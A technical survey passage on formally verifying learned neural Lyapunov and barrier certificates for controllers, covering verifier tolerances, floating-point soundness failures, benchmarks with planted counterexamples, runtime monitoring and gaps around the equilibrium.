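- Simulated trajectories: the program draws random starting states from the estimated region of attraction and checks that each run reaches the target.

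The first two checks test the certificate, while the third tests only the controller and the estimated region. The checks give clearly different results in an ablation that removes parts of the two-stage training method. The first stage uses samples from inside and outside the current estimate to train V towards a function that rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. The second stage is counterexample-guided training with gradient search. The table shows the share of runs that passed each check for the pole on a cart.

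| Training | Formal proof | Gradient attack | Simulated trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, with random samples in the first | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results were the same on the six-variable drone, except that the full method has no formal result there. After the first stage alone, every run had a controller that worked in simulation, so simulation tests would have accepted it, but its certificate was wrong. The second stage alone failed even the weakest check, because counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them unless the controller already nearly works.

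Li and colleagues remark that a formal proof implies the two weaker checks. This is true of the gradient attack but not quite of the trajectories, because the proof excludes a small sublevel set around the target and shows only that trajectories enter it.

The 12-variable drone passed only the third check, in which a million simulations all converged. This result supports a statistical bound on the failure rate. If a share q of starting states led to failure, n independent runs would all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000,000 gives q ≈ 0.000003. So with 95% confidence, at most about 3 in a million starting states fail, provided that they come from the same distribution as the samples and that the simulator and its time limit are adequate.

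That is a strong result for a machine whose starting states follow that distribution. At 10,000 starts a day, it allows at most about one failure a month. It gives much less information about where failures might be. In 12 dimensions, a box a third as wide as the region in every direction holds only 1.9 millionths of the region's volume. Even if every start in such a box failed, a million samples drawn uniformly at random from the region would miss the box 15% of the time. A machine that always starts from the same few states could start inside that box every day. The bound also does not apply to the Lyapunov inequality, which longer gradient attacks had shown to be false at some states.

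### Why the acceptance test should differ

Training stops the first time its search for violations finds none, so that last search is weak evidence that the candidate is valid. Suppose each search independently has a 5% chance of missing an invalid candidate's violations. Across 20 invalid candidates in a row, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and training stops at the first miss. Repeating the search on that candidate with new random starts would find a violation 95% of the time.

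New random starting points do not help if the search systematically misses some violations. Training removes the violations that the search can reach but does not target the others, so those that survive tend to be where the search performs badly. An acceptance test should therefore maximize a different function, use a different step size, choose its starting points differently and run for longer. Li and colleagues found such violations on the 12-variable drone by searching for longer from more starting points. For smaller systems, their verifier searches for counterexamples within single boxes, usually the one with the worst bound, which is easier than searching the whole region and can find violations that training missed.

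The test should also use separately written code where possible. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* was meant to skip only states whose coordinates were all below 0.1 in absolute value, in a box where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues found that for a six-variable aircraft model, its code skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1, because it checked the smallest coordinate instead of the largest. This excluded 47% of the box (1 − 0.9⁶) rather than the intended millionth. After the original authors corrected the code, training on that system no longer succeeded.

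Even if training runs against a sound verifier a thousand times, the final pass is still a proof of the formula, because a sound verifier never accepts a false formula. The remaining risk is that the formula omits a condition needed for safety.

### Monitoring an unverified barrier

If no verifier can handle a system, one can still test its certificate while the system runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems with random disturbances. The barrier B is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Its expected value after the next step must not exceed its current value. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the value of B at the start.

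A learned barrier may get the expected value wrong. The monitor tests this value by betting on increases in B. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at every step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B. It chooses the stake λ before observing δ, and keeps λ small enough that the capital cannot become negative. If the barrier condition holds, the capital does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm that goes off when the capital reaches 20 then has a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 20, or 5%, per run, however long the run lasts and whenever the operator looks. Across 1,000 runs with a valid barrier, that still allows an average of up to 50 false alarms.

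The monitor needs no model of the dynamics because it tests the barrier against the real machine. It can therefore also detect that the disturbances have changed since training. But it collects evidence only at the states the machine visits, so the absence of an alarm does not validate the barrier elsewhere.

Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the barrier condition, not a prediction that the machine is about to become unsafe. An alarm can also come too late. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 at every step. After 18 steps it reaches 1 and no longer rules out that the state is unsafe. With a stake of λ = 2, the capital is then only 1.1¹⁸ ≈ 5.6, well below the 20 needed for an alarm. A stake of about 3.7 would raise the alarm in time, but the monitor can use it only if B never drops by more than about 0.27 in one step. Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor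 on a learned robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The monitor, combined with a predefined intervention after an alarm, reduced the number of unsafe runs and added 0.43 milliseconds per step.

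## Tolerances, rounding and wrong models in the verifier

The proofs described so far depend on the verifier's arithmetic, its code and the equations it receives. An error in any of these can let an invalid certificate pass, even if the check covers every state.

### A tolerance that V can shrink below

In their tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues give a short program as a template for checking a discrete-time Lyapunov function. With F(x) as the next state, the program accepts V if

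V(F(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 0.000001

at every state in the box where both coordinates lie between −2 and 2. The small number on the right is there because of the equilibrium. The left side is exactly zero at that state, and the tool accepts only strict inequalities.

Now take the unstable system F(x) = 2x, which doubles its distance from the origin at every step, and let V = 10⁻⁸‖x‖². V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. The left side is 4V − V + 0.1V = 3.1V, which never exceeds 0.00000025 because ‖x‖² is at most 8 on the box. V therefore passes, even though a trajectory that starts at (0.001, 0) leaves the box after 11 steps.

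The inequality proves that the next value of V is below 0.9V + 10⁻⁶, so V must approach 10⁻⁵ or less along any trajectory that stays in the box. This puts the system within about 0.003 of the origin if V = ‖x‖², but only within 32 if V = 10⁻⁸‖x‖², a bound that extends far outside the box. A tolerance τ with a decrease rate κ leaves the set {V ≤ τ/κ} unresolved, and this set acts like an excluded region whose size depends on how the network scales V.

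Fixing the scale of V before the check prevents this. Dividing V by its smallest value on the edge of the box turns c‖x‖² into ‖x‖²/4 for any c. 3.1V then reaches 6.2, so the verifier rejects the candidate. Dropping the constant and requiring a purely relative decrease, V(F(x)) ≤ 0.9V(x), also works, because scaling V multiplies both sides by the same factor. For the doubling system, this condition becomes 4V ≤ 0.9V, which is false at every non-zero state.

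Li and colleagues say that the template is simplified. Their full condition for regions of attraction, which Yang and colleagues also used, requires a relative decrease and has no tolerance. It rejects the doubling system, so the template is a simplification for teaching and not an error in their theory. But readers may well copy the template because it comes with code. At the equilibrium, the full condition holds only with equality, so anyone who implements it with strict inequalities still has to treat that state separately.

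Gradient descent can produce a candidate that passes this way. Suppose V = q²‖x‖², only q is trainable, and the loss is the average of 3.1V over the box. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step shrinks q by about 17%. Starting from q = 1, V passes after 48 steps. Adding an offset to the loss would not prevent this, because shrinking q would still lower the loss. This calculation is for a constructed system with no controller to improve, and Li and colleagues report no trained candidate that passed this way. The tolerance in dReal is safer, because it can cause false alarms but not false proofs.

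### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers round. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives zero when computed from left to right, and 2020 when the two large numbers cancel first.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding error to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that translates a network into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial or open-source solver. Their network has a neuron that must compute ω − ω + 1 for some inputs, with ω at least 2⁵⁴. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the solver adds the 1 to ω first, the 1 is lost to rounding, and the verifier reports that the network gives the same label to every input. They tried 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three solvers, and MIPVerify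 was wrong every time.

A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 50 layers, with a typical weight of only about 2. The attack still worked in at least 92% of cases. It can hide a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier that is triggered by a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeats the attack, presumably because the large terms no longer cancel. They expect other numerical attacks to survive this defence.

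In that attack, the solver gets the real-number answer wrong. A verifier with perfect arithmetic can also give a misleading result if the deployed code rounds. Suppose the deployed network adds 1 to ω first, loses the 1 to rounding, and outputs 0. A proof that the output is 1 would be correct in exact arithmetic but would not apply to the function the machine computes.

Nobody has to build a special network for a proof and the running code to disagree. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two image classifiers with a standard method for resisting small changes to the image. They then searched for false proofs in three steps:

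1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its label.
2. They used the verifier to find the changed image that came closest to altering the label.
3. They added random changes of about 0.0000002 to that image until the running network gave the wrong label.

They tested five implementations of the same network on 32 images from each of two datasets and found a wrong label in 82 of the 320 cases. Every implementation failed at least eight times. The worst used a fast GPU convolution method with larger rounding errors and failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

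These are demonstrated false claims about ordinarily trained networks, but Jia and Rinard had tuned the brightness of the images to within about a ten-millionth of the point where the proof fails. We can therefore infer little from the result about how often rounding invalidates a proof on an untuned image, and it is not evidence that training moves networks towards such errors.

Looser bounds gave some accidental protection. CROWN, an earlier relative of alpha-beta-CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but for none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove such a narrow margin. Jia and Rinard still built a network that CROWN wrongly verified as robust. CROWN merges layers whose neurons are always active, so its rounding differs from that of the running network, which keeps the layers separate.

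Jia and Rinard point out that a safety margin guarantees nothing unless it covers a proved bound on the rounding error, since a network can multiply a tiny error by 10⁷ in its last layer. Without such a bound, it is not enough to verify changes of up to 0.1 and claim robustness only up to 0.09999. One sound approach rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The proof must also cover the arithmetic of the running network, so switching to a faster convolution routine can invalidate it. Another sound approach restricts weights and activations to coarse fixed steps, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the error.

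Rounding matters less at run time for a Lyapunov certificate than for a classifier. The machine runs the controller but normally never evaluates the Lyapunov function V, which is needed only for the proof. Rounding in the deployed code therefore affects only the control input, and for a controller with ordinary weights that error is usually far smaller than the uncertainty in a robot's mass or friction. Rounding inside the verifier can still make the proof wrong. When a barrier function is used as a safety filter, the machine evaluates it at every step, so rounding in the deployed code affects the barrier's value too.

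### Benchmarks with known answers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares the answers of different tools. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A false proof is not penalized if no tool finds a counterexample.

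In 2023, Marabou, one of the competing verifiers, reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark built on vision transformers, and no other tool could refute them. The competition's organisers later found that the proofs were unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built test cases with known answers. They trained small classifiers to give the wrong label at one chosen point near the edge of the permitted changes, and the right label at every other point that a gradient search could find. They then attacked each case from 1,000 random starts, with 5,000 steps each, and with a second suite of attacks. They kept only the planted errors that none of these attacks found, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an input with the right label.

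A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases is wrong. Three of the tested tools did so:

- alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT accepted false claims about networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of an image by its mean. On the network with nine planted errors, alpha-beta-CROWN accepted all nine with one splitting method and six with the other.
- The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 29 of the 30 false claims about one network with tanh activations and two vision transformers.

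The first fault was in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both tools. It returned wrong bounds without warning when pooling windows overlapped or left gaps. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected that its fault came from its connection to an outside solver, but the cause remains unknown. Pooling layers are used mainly for images, and the pooling error is no particular reason to doubt certificates for controllers without them.

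The competition adopted the idea. Every SoundnessBench instance in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) has a counterexample, which makes false proofs easy to recognise. In the original benchmark, half of the generated cases had no planted error, so that developers could not assume every claim was false.

Such a test also depends on what counts as a counterexample. Suppose a network's output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99995. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input that produces this maximum counts as a counterexample, although the claim is true. Ladner and colleagues note that under the old rules two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output meets the specification only within 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers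 cannot use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

SoundnessBench shows that the faults exist but does not show that certificate training triggers them. But if the verifier has a bug, each round of training is another chance to produce a candidate that triggers it. Certified training might trigger the bug sooner, because gradient descent directly lowers the bound that the faulty code computes. If the same library also does the final check, the error goes unnoticed.

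### Certificates that allow for errors in the dynamics

Even a verifier with no bugs only proves a claim about equations, which the real machine will not follow exactly. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, let the true next state lie anywhere within a distance δ of the predicted one. Their reach-while-avoid certificate V must normally fall by at least ε at every step outside the goal. In the robust version, it must fall by a positive amount for every next state within δ of the prediction.

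If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, an error of δ in the predicted next state can raise the next value of V by at most Lδ. A verified decrease of ε is then still at least ε − Lδ, so the proof holds for any error smaller than ε/L. Unlike a fixed tolerance, this limit does not change when the network rescales V, because ε and L scale by the same factor.

If the pendulum from the beginning has unit mass and length, a time step of 0.05 seconds, and a certificate with ε = 0.1 and L = 5, the proof tolerates errors below 0.02. If the true friction is 0.2 but the model uses 0.1, the predicted velocity is off by about 0.005 times the current velocity, so the certificate covers the error only at speeds below 4 radians per second. An engineer who measures the error at low speed and uses it as δ everywhere gets a valid proof that doesn't apply to the real pendulum at higher speeds.

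Wang and colleagues train for robustness in three ways. The first searches for the worst next state near each prediction. Because the search may miss that state, a zero loss does not prove the robust condition, even at the sampled states. The second adds Lδ to the required decrease, so a zero loss proves the robust condition, but only at the sampled states. The third keeps L small by penalising the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, which is an upper bound on L for the whole network. If a verifier also proves the ordinary conditions at every relevant state, the robust guarantee holds there too. On a pendulum and a spacecraft docking task, these methods raised the certified error bound by up to 4.6 times and the success rate under strong disturbances by up to 2.4 times.

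A related theorem in Li and colleagues' tutorial uses a relative decrease. The next value of V can be at most (1 − κ)V + v, where v bounds the effect of the disturbance. This inequality has the same form as the template's, with the tolerance treated as a disturbance. Trajectories stay in {V < ρ} as long as v/κ is at most ρ and the next state never leaves the box. These two added conditions rule out the doubling system.

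### Proofs from a single recorded trajectory

Sometimes the system's equations are unknown. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the verifier's model from one recorded trajectory. They assume that the next state is a weighted sum of known terms, such as x and x³, with unknown weights. If the recording is varied enough, it determines the weights exactly.

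A constructed example needs only two steps. Let the true system be F(x) = 0.5x + 0.1x³, and start it at 1. It moves to 0.6 and then to 0.3216. With a and b as the unknown weights of x and x³, the recording gives

a + b = 0.6
0.6a + 0.216b = 0.3216

and the only solution is a = 0.5, b = 0.1. A solver can now check a barrier against these equations as if an engineer had written them down.

The proof assumes that the data matrix has full row rank, that the list of terms is complete, and that the measurements are free of noise. The first assumption means that every term can be distinguished from the others in the recording, and anyone can check it from the data. The other two are harder to confirm.

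Suppose the list in the example contained only x, and the engineer used only the first step. The fitted model would be F(x) = 0.6x, and a verifier would correctly prove that the model shrinks every state. But the real system moves from 3 to 4.2 and keeps growing. The second step would reveal the mistake, since the model predicts 0.36 and the real value is 0.3216. But a missing term can go unnoticed if it is negligible along the recording and large elsewhere.

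Noise does less damage here, but the proof no longer applies exactly to the real system. If the last measurement is 0.3226, off by 0.001, the fitted weights are about 0.5026 and 0.0974. In this model, every state below about 2.26 converges to zero, while the real system's threshold is √5, or about 2.24. A solver could use the model to prove that a start at 2.25 is safe, although the real state would grow without bound.

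Wooding and colleagues also relax the barrier condition. In their convention, B is at most zero at the start and may rise by up to ε in a single step, but after k steps it must be no higher than it was before them. Unsafe states must have B above (k − 1)ε, which is the highest value the temporary rises can produce. This allows more functions to pass, but the fitted model has to predict k steps ahead, and errors in its weights can accumulate over those steps. Wooding and colleagues point to existing methods for handling noisy data and missing terms with a known bound. Those methods assume a limit on the error instead of assuming there is none, and the engineer still has to justify that limit for the real machine.

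## 2025–2026: Rechecking published controllers and closing the gap around the equilibrium

Even with perfect arithmetic and the right equations, a verifier can prove too little if the target is not an equilibrium of the closed loop. In 2025, Li and colleagues checked whether the target was an equilibrium in two published methods. The test needs no solver, only an evaluation of the controller network at the target and a comparison of its output with the input that would hold the system there.

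### What the audit found

The released code for *Neural Lyapunov Control* forces the steering to zero at the vehicle's target, but the vehicle is supposed to follow a circle, and with zero steering it drives off along the tangent. Li and colleagues' equations give the rate of change of the heading error at the target as (v/l)u − v/r, where v is the speed, l is a length of the vehicle, u is the steering input and r is the radius of the circle. This rate must be zero for the vehicle to stay on the circle, so the correct input is u = l/r. An open issue on the project's GitHub page describes the same mistake.

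The design of the other method, Wang and Fazlyab's, does not fix the value of the controller's output at the target. In addition to the output of 0.3733 for the double integrator, the audit found an output of −0.0633 there for the Van der Pol oscillator. The correct input is zero for both systems.

It is less clear whether these controllers had passed a formal check. Chang and colleagues reported a proof for the vehicle that excluded a ball of radius 0.1, but the audit examined the released code, which may not have produced the weights they verified. Li and colleagues mention that Wang and Fazlyab's method includes a check between two levels of V, which suggests that the check skips a sublevel set. They do not report which checkpoints passed the check or how large the skipped set was.

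If verification excludes a ball around the origin, a candidate can pass only if every resting point other than the origin lies inside that ball, because V̇ is zero wherever the system rests. Suppose the controller near the origin is u(0) − k₁x₁ − k₂x₂. The Van der Pol oscillator then rests at x₁ = −0.0633/(1 + k₁), which is inside a ball of radius 0.1 for any k₁ ≥ 0. The double integrator rests at 0.3733/k₁, which is inside only if k₁ exceeds 3.7. The vehicle rests at a distance of l/(rk₁) from its path, so k₁ would have to exceed 10l/r. Excluding a ball may therefore have allowed some of these errors to pass verification, but the audit does not show that it did.

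### How an excluded region hides an offset

A constructed example isolates the effect. Let ẋ = −x + b with a small b > 0, and let V = x². The system settles at b instead of 0, and

V̇ = 2x(b − x),

which is positive only between 0 and b. A check that skips |x| < ρ passes whenever b is less than ρ. With more state variables and V = ‖x‖², the violations fill a ball that has the line from 0 to b as its diameter, so the same comparison applies.

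With a stronger controller, a larger offset can go undetected. For ẋ = −kx + b, the violations lie between 0 and b/k, so training on counterexamples can move them into the unchecked ball around the target by raising k. This brings the resting point closer to the target, but the offset b remains.

### Excluding a sublevel set

After a check that skips a ball, the set in which trajectories provably end up can extend far beyond the ball. Li and colleagues avoid this mismatch by skipping a sublevel set instead. They choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and check two conditions in a box:

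- V̇ < 0 at every state in the box with c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂,
- the velocity points into the box at every state on its surface with V ≤ c₂.

If both hold, no trajectory leaves {V ≤ c₂} or {V ≤ c₁}, and every trajectory that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time. (Both sets include only states in the box.)

A trajectory cannot leave the larger set, because the velocity points inwards on the surface of the box and V is falling at the level c₂. As in the proof of the Lyapunov theorem, V falls to c₁ within (c₂ − c₁)/m seconds, where −m is the largest value of V̇ in the band between the two levels. The trajectory cannot leave the smaller set afterwards, because V would have to rise through the band.

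The finite-time guarantee depends on checking the level V = c₁, which the theorem's formula omits but the explanation below it includes. The earlier unstable example, ẋ = x(0.05² − x²) with V = x², satisfies the printed formula when c₁ = 0.0025, but trajectories that start outside |x| = 0.05 approach that boundary and never reach it.

Choosing the levels is the expensive part. Small violations usually survive near c₁ and c₂ after training, and the usual way to find levels that pass is bisection, with a full verification run for every guess. Locating both levels to within a thousandth of the initial range takes about 20 runs. For the pole on a cart, where one run took 21 hours, that could mean up to 18 days. Li and colleagues instead move the levels during a single run:

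1. The program bounds V and V̇ over a batch of small boxes. It discards every box that lies outside the band or on which V̇ is certainly negative.
2. It searches the worst remaining box for a counterexample.
3. If it finds one where V has the value v, it raises c₁ to just above v or lowers c₂ to just below v, whichever level is closer.
4. It splits the remaining boxes and repeats until none are left or the two levels meet.

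Boxes that have passed don't need rechecking, because the band only shrinks. The printed algorithm covers only the first condition. The surface of the box needs a separate check, and lowering c₂ can only make that check easier.

On the unstable example, every counterexample has V < 0.0025, and this method raises c₁ in response until it is just above 0.0025. The resulting guarantee is true and useful, because it shows that trajectories come within slightly more than 0.05 of the target and stay there.

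### What a pass with moving levels means

A program that can move its own levels can pass a very poor candidate. Suppose the levels start at c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.99, and V̇ is positive only where V is close to 0.45 or 0.55. If the search finds the violation near 0.45 first, it raises c₁ above 0.45 and then above 0.55. The proof then covers the band from 0.55 to 0.99 and skips more than half the range of V. If the search finds the violation near 0.55 first, it lowers c₂ twice, and the proof covers 0.01 to 0.45. Both runs report "verified", but the first shows that trajectories from a large region reach a large set, and the second shows that trajectories from a smaller region come close to the minimum.

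In the extreme case, the region between the levels almost vanishes. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) ran the method on a two-link robot arm. Two runs certified only an infinitesimal domain and the others produced no certificate, so the researchers recorded an error for the whole benchmark.

A thin band can also be deliberate. For the six-variable drone, Li and colleagues set c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.20001. The proof establishes safety, since it shows that trajectories starting in {V ≤ 0.2} never leave it, but it does not show that the drone approaches its target. A drone that circled forever at V = 0.19 would also pass.

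Even when both levels look good, the skipped set may include states away from the target. In a constructed example, the target is 0, V = x²(x − 2)², and the system follows the downward slope of V, so ẋ = −4x(x − 1)(x − 2). V̇ is negative except at 0, 1 and 2. With c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.9, the check passes because V is 0 at two of these states and 1 at the third. But {V ≤ 0.9} consists of two separate intervals, one around 0 and one around 2, and every trajectory that starts in the second settles at 2. The theorem remains true because {V ≤ 0.01} also has a piece around 2. Li and colleagues check the inequalities and also simulate trajectories, and a simulation that started in the second interval would reveal the problem.

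They also report that the set the check skips takes up less than 0.1% of the estimated region of attraction for their two-variable systems and the pole on a cart. These percentages are small partly because the regions are very large. For the pendulum with the stronger motor, the skipped set has an area of 0.36, or 0.012% of the region. A disc of that area has a radius of 0.34, or about 19 degrees if read as radians, and an elongated set would reach further in some direction. For the pole on a cart, the skipped set is 0.003% of the region, and a four-dimensional ball of the same volume has a radius of 0.24.

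For the six-variable systems, none of 50 million samples landed in the skipped set, and Li and colleagues list its volume as zero. This doesn't rule out a sizeable skipped set. The final training box for the drone has a volume of about 4.2 billion. If the samples were spread evenly over a box of that size, zero hits would still allow a skipped volume of up to about 250 at 95% confidence, which is the volume of a six-dimensional ball of radius 1.9. The distance from the target to the farthest point of {V ≤ c₁} would be more useful. The levels listed for this drone, 0.096 and 0.89, presumably rest on gradient attacks, because the formal proof covers only the thin band.

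### Shrinking the hole

Hyperlyve keeps the excluded region around the origin but makes it much smaller. It uses a ReLU network for V and checks each of the network's linear regions separately. A linear function on a bounded polyhedron has its minimum at a corner, so the verifier can check that V is positive by evaluating it only at the corners. The gradient of V is constant within a region, so the decrease condition becomes g·f(x) < 0 with a fixed vector g. The verifier then has to bound only the dynamics, not a product of two changing functions.

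Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states whose coordinates are all smaller than 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. They give the corresponding radius as about 10⁻⁴ for the second version of Fossil, 10⁻² for LyZNet and 0.1 for the method of Li and colleagues, and attribute the difference to the tighter bounds. The shape of V should also help. For ẋ = −x, the smooth function V = x² falls at a rate of 2 × 10⁻¹² at x = 10⁻⁶, while V = |x|, which a ReLU network can represent exactly, falls at a rate of 10⁻⁶.

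A ReLU network can be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere only if the origin is a corner of its linear regions. The training program ensures this by removing the constant terms from the first layer. It also shifts the output after every round so that V(0) = 0.

An earlier version of the tool, in *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026), used the same hole but handled only networks with one hidden layer. It tested the decrease condition with a sampling-based optimiser that is guaranteed to find the worst state only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so a pass from that version was the result of a heuristic search. The newer version bounds g·f(x) over whole regions and splits them where the bounds are too loose.

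The largest system Yarbrough and colleagues certified was a model of an epidemic on a ten-node network, which took 77 seconds to certify, including training. The hardest was the two-link arm, with four state variables and a neural controller, which took 53 minutes. Hyperlyve checked the final, valid function for the arm in 143 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN and another leading verifier both reached a one-hour limit on the same function. Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample for every region that fails. On an early candidate for one three-variable system, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

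The method assumes that the origin is the only equilibrium in the domain. Outside the hole, the check enforces this because V̇ = 0 at any equilibrium, which makes the candidate fail. An offset like the ones in the audit would also fail unless it left the equilibrium within about 10⁻⁶ of the target, which is a micrometre for a position in metres.

The other limitation is that V can keep decreasing along a trajectory even as it leaves the box. Yarbrough and colleagues treat the whole box as certified and contrast this with methods that certify only a sublevel set. One of their benchmarks is the system from Abate and colleagues' worked example, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, on the square where both variables lie between −10 and 10. At the corner (10, 10), x₁ grows at a rate of 90, so the state leaves the square immediately and reaches x₁ ≈ 8,100 before turning back. The check on the square does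 not prove that it comes back. Obtaining a region of attraction from such a certificate still requires finding a sublevel set that fits inside the box.

### Proving the inner region separately

A solver has trouble near the equilibrium because V̇ is tiny there, but linearization works well in that region. Let A be the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the origin. When f(0) = 0, the origin is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, and unstable if any eigenvalue has a positive real part.

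In the unstable example with r = 0.05, f(x) = r²x − x³, so the derivative at the origin is r² = 0.0025. Because this is positive, a one-line calculation shows the instability that the check with an excluded ball missed. The premise f(0) = 0 needs a separate check. For ẋ = −x + b with b ≠ 0, the derivative at the origin is −1, which looks stable, but the origin is not an equilibrium.

Passing this test and the outer check is still not enough. Consider the constructed system

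ẋ = −x(x² − 0.02²)(x² − 0.05²)

with V = x² and the ball |x| < 0.1 excluded. The derivative at the origin is −0.000001, so the origin is stable, and V falls everywhere outside the ball. But between 0.02 and 0.05 the state moves away from the origin, and every trajectory that enters the ball from outside settles at 0.05 or −0.05. The linear test holds only on some neighbourhood of the origin, which here has a radius of 0.02. The inner proof has to give an explicit radius and cover everything that the outer check skips.

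*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* derives such a radius. Its V is the square of a network's output, shifted to be zero at the origin, plus a quadratic term xᵀPx. The method chooses P from the trained weights so that V as a whole matches a Lyapunov function of the linear approximation up to second order. Near the origin this gives V̇ = −α‖x‖² plus a remainder of third order, where α is a positive constant. In one dimension, with V = x² and ẋ = −x + g(x) where |g(x)| ≤ Cx², the calculation is short:

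V̇ ≤ −2x²(1 − C|x|),

so V falls for 0 < |x| < 1/C. The general formula also accounts for the size of the network's weights. dReal then checks the states beyond the radius. The two examples have two variables each and use a radius of 10⁻⁴. The paper does not list the radii that the formula gives for them, but only very large weights or very steep dynamics would bring the result below 10⁻⁴.

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) first identify a system's equations from measurements, then divide the verification similarly. An SMT solver checks the outer region, and a linear approximation with a convex optimisation program covers the inner ball.

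Linearisation is inconclusive when no eigenvalue has a positive real part but at least one has a real part of zero. For example, the system ẋ = −x³ converges to the origin, but the derivative of −x³ there is 0. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, from August 2026, handles many such cases by comparing the system ẋ = f(x) with its lowest-order terms, f_d. These terms must be homogeneous, meaning that scaling x by a factor s scales f_d by s^d for some degree d ≥ 1. The origin must be stable for f_d alone, and the rest of f must shrink faster than ‖x‖^d near the origin. When the leading terms are linear, d is 1 and the stability requirement reduces to the eigenvalue test.

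The candidate has the form

H(x) = V_p(x) · exp(N(x) − N(0)),

where V_p is a Lyapunov function already verified for the leading part, called the anchor, and N is an ordinary network. The exponential is always positive, so H is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere for any weights. It also falls near the origin for any weights, because the network's contribution to Ḣ is at least one power of ‖x‖ smaller than the anchor's. For ẋ = −x³ with V_p = x² and N(x) = wx,

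Ḣ = −x⁴(2 + wx) · exp(wx),

which is negative for 0 < |x| < 2/|w|. A steeper network leaves a smaller safe neighbourhood. At w = 100, its radius is 0.02. The method therefore bounds the slope of the trained network and calculates a radius that the inner proof covers.

For the outer shell, the solver checks Ḣ divided by H and by ‖x‖^(d−1), which has the same sign as Ḣ. In the example, this ratio is −(2 + wx), which approaches −2 at the origin. Ḣ itself is only about −2 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 0.01 with w = 1, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 could not distinguish it from zero. If H also exceeds the chosen level everywhere on the domain's boundary, every trajectory that starts in the sublevel set converges to the origin.

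Both systems with a full formal proof have two variables. One is a model of two connected electrical generators. The other has no linear terms, and no polynomial Lyapunov function exists for its cubic leading part. Alpha-beta-CROWN took 20 seconds on the first and 53 on the second, while dReal took 1,045 and 346. For the third system, which has ten variables, the paper reports only that about a million random samples revealed no violation, which it calls numerical evidence rather than a certificate. None of the three examples includes a trained controller.

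### Networks with a single minimum

An anchored network puts the zero of V at the equilibrium, but V can still have other local minima further out. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) rules these out through the structure of the network. It sets V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is an invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0. Each layer leaves some variables unchanged, then multiplies the others by positive factors and shifts them, using factors and shifts that depend only on the unchanged variables. Each layer can therefore be undone exactly, so Ψ stretches and bends the space without folding it. V then has the same basic shape as ‖x‖², with one minimum at the origin and no other point where its gradient is zero.

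A training loss that penalizes only positive values of V̇ can miss an unwanted equilibrium. Zhong and colleagues give the function V = x² + sin²(πx), whose slope is zero at P ≈ 0.558 and Q ≈ 0.903. Suppose the closed loop is ẋ = −x(x − P)(x − Q) on −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5. Every trajectory that starts above P then settles at Q instead of 0. But V̇ is zero at 0, P and Q and negative everywhere else, so the loss max(0, V̇) is zero at every possible sample, and adding P or Q to the data as a counterexample changes nothing. An offset in the loss helps, though Zhong and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove the problem.

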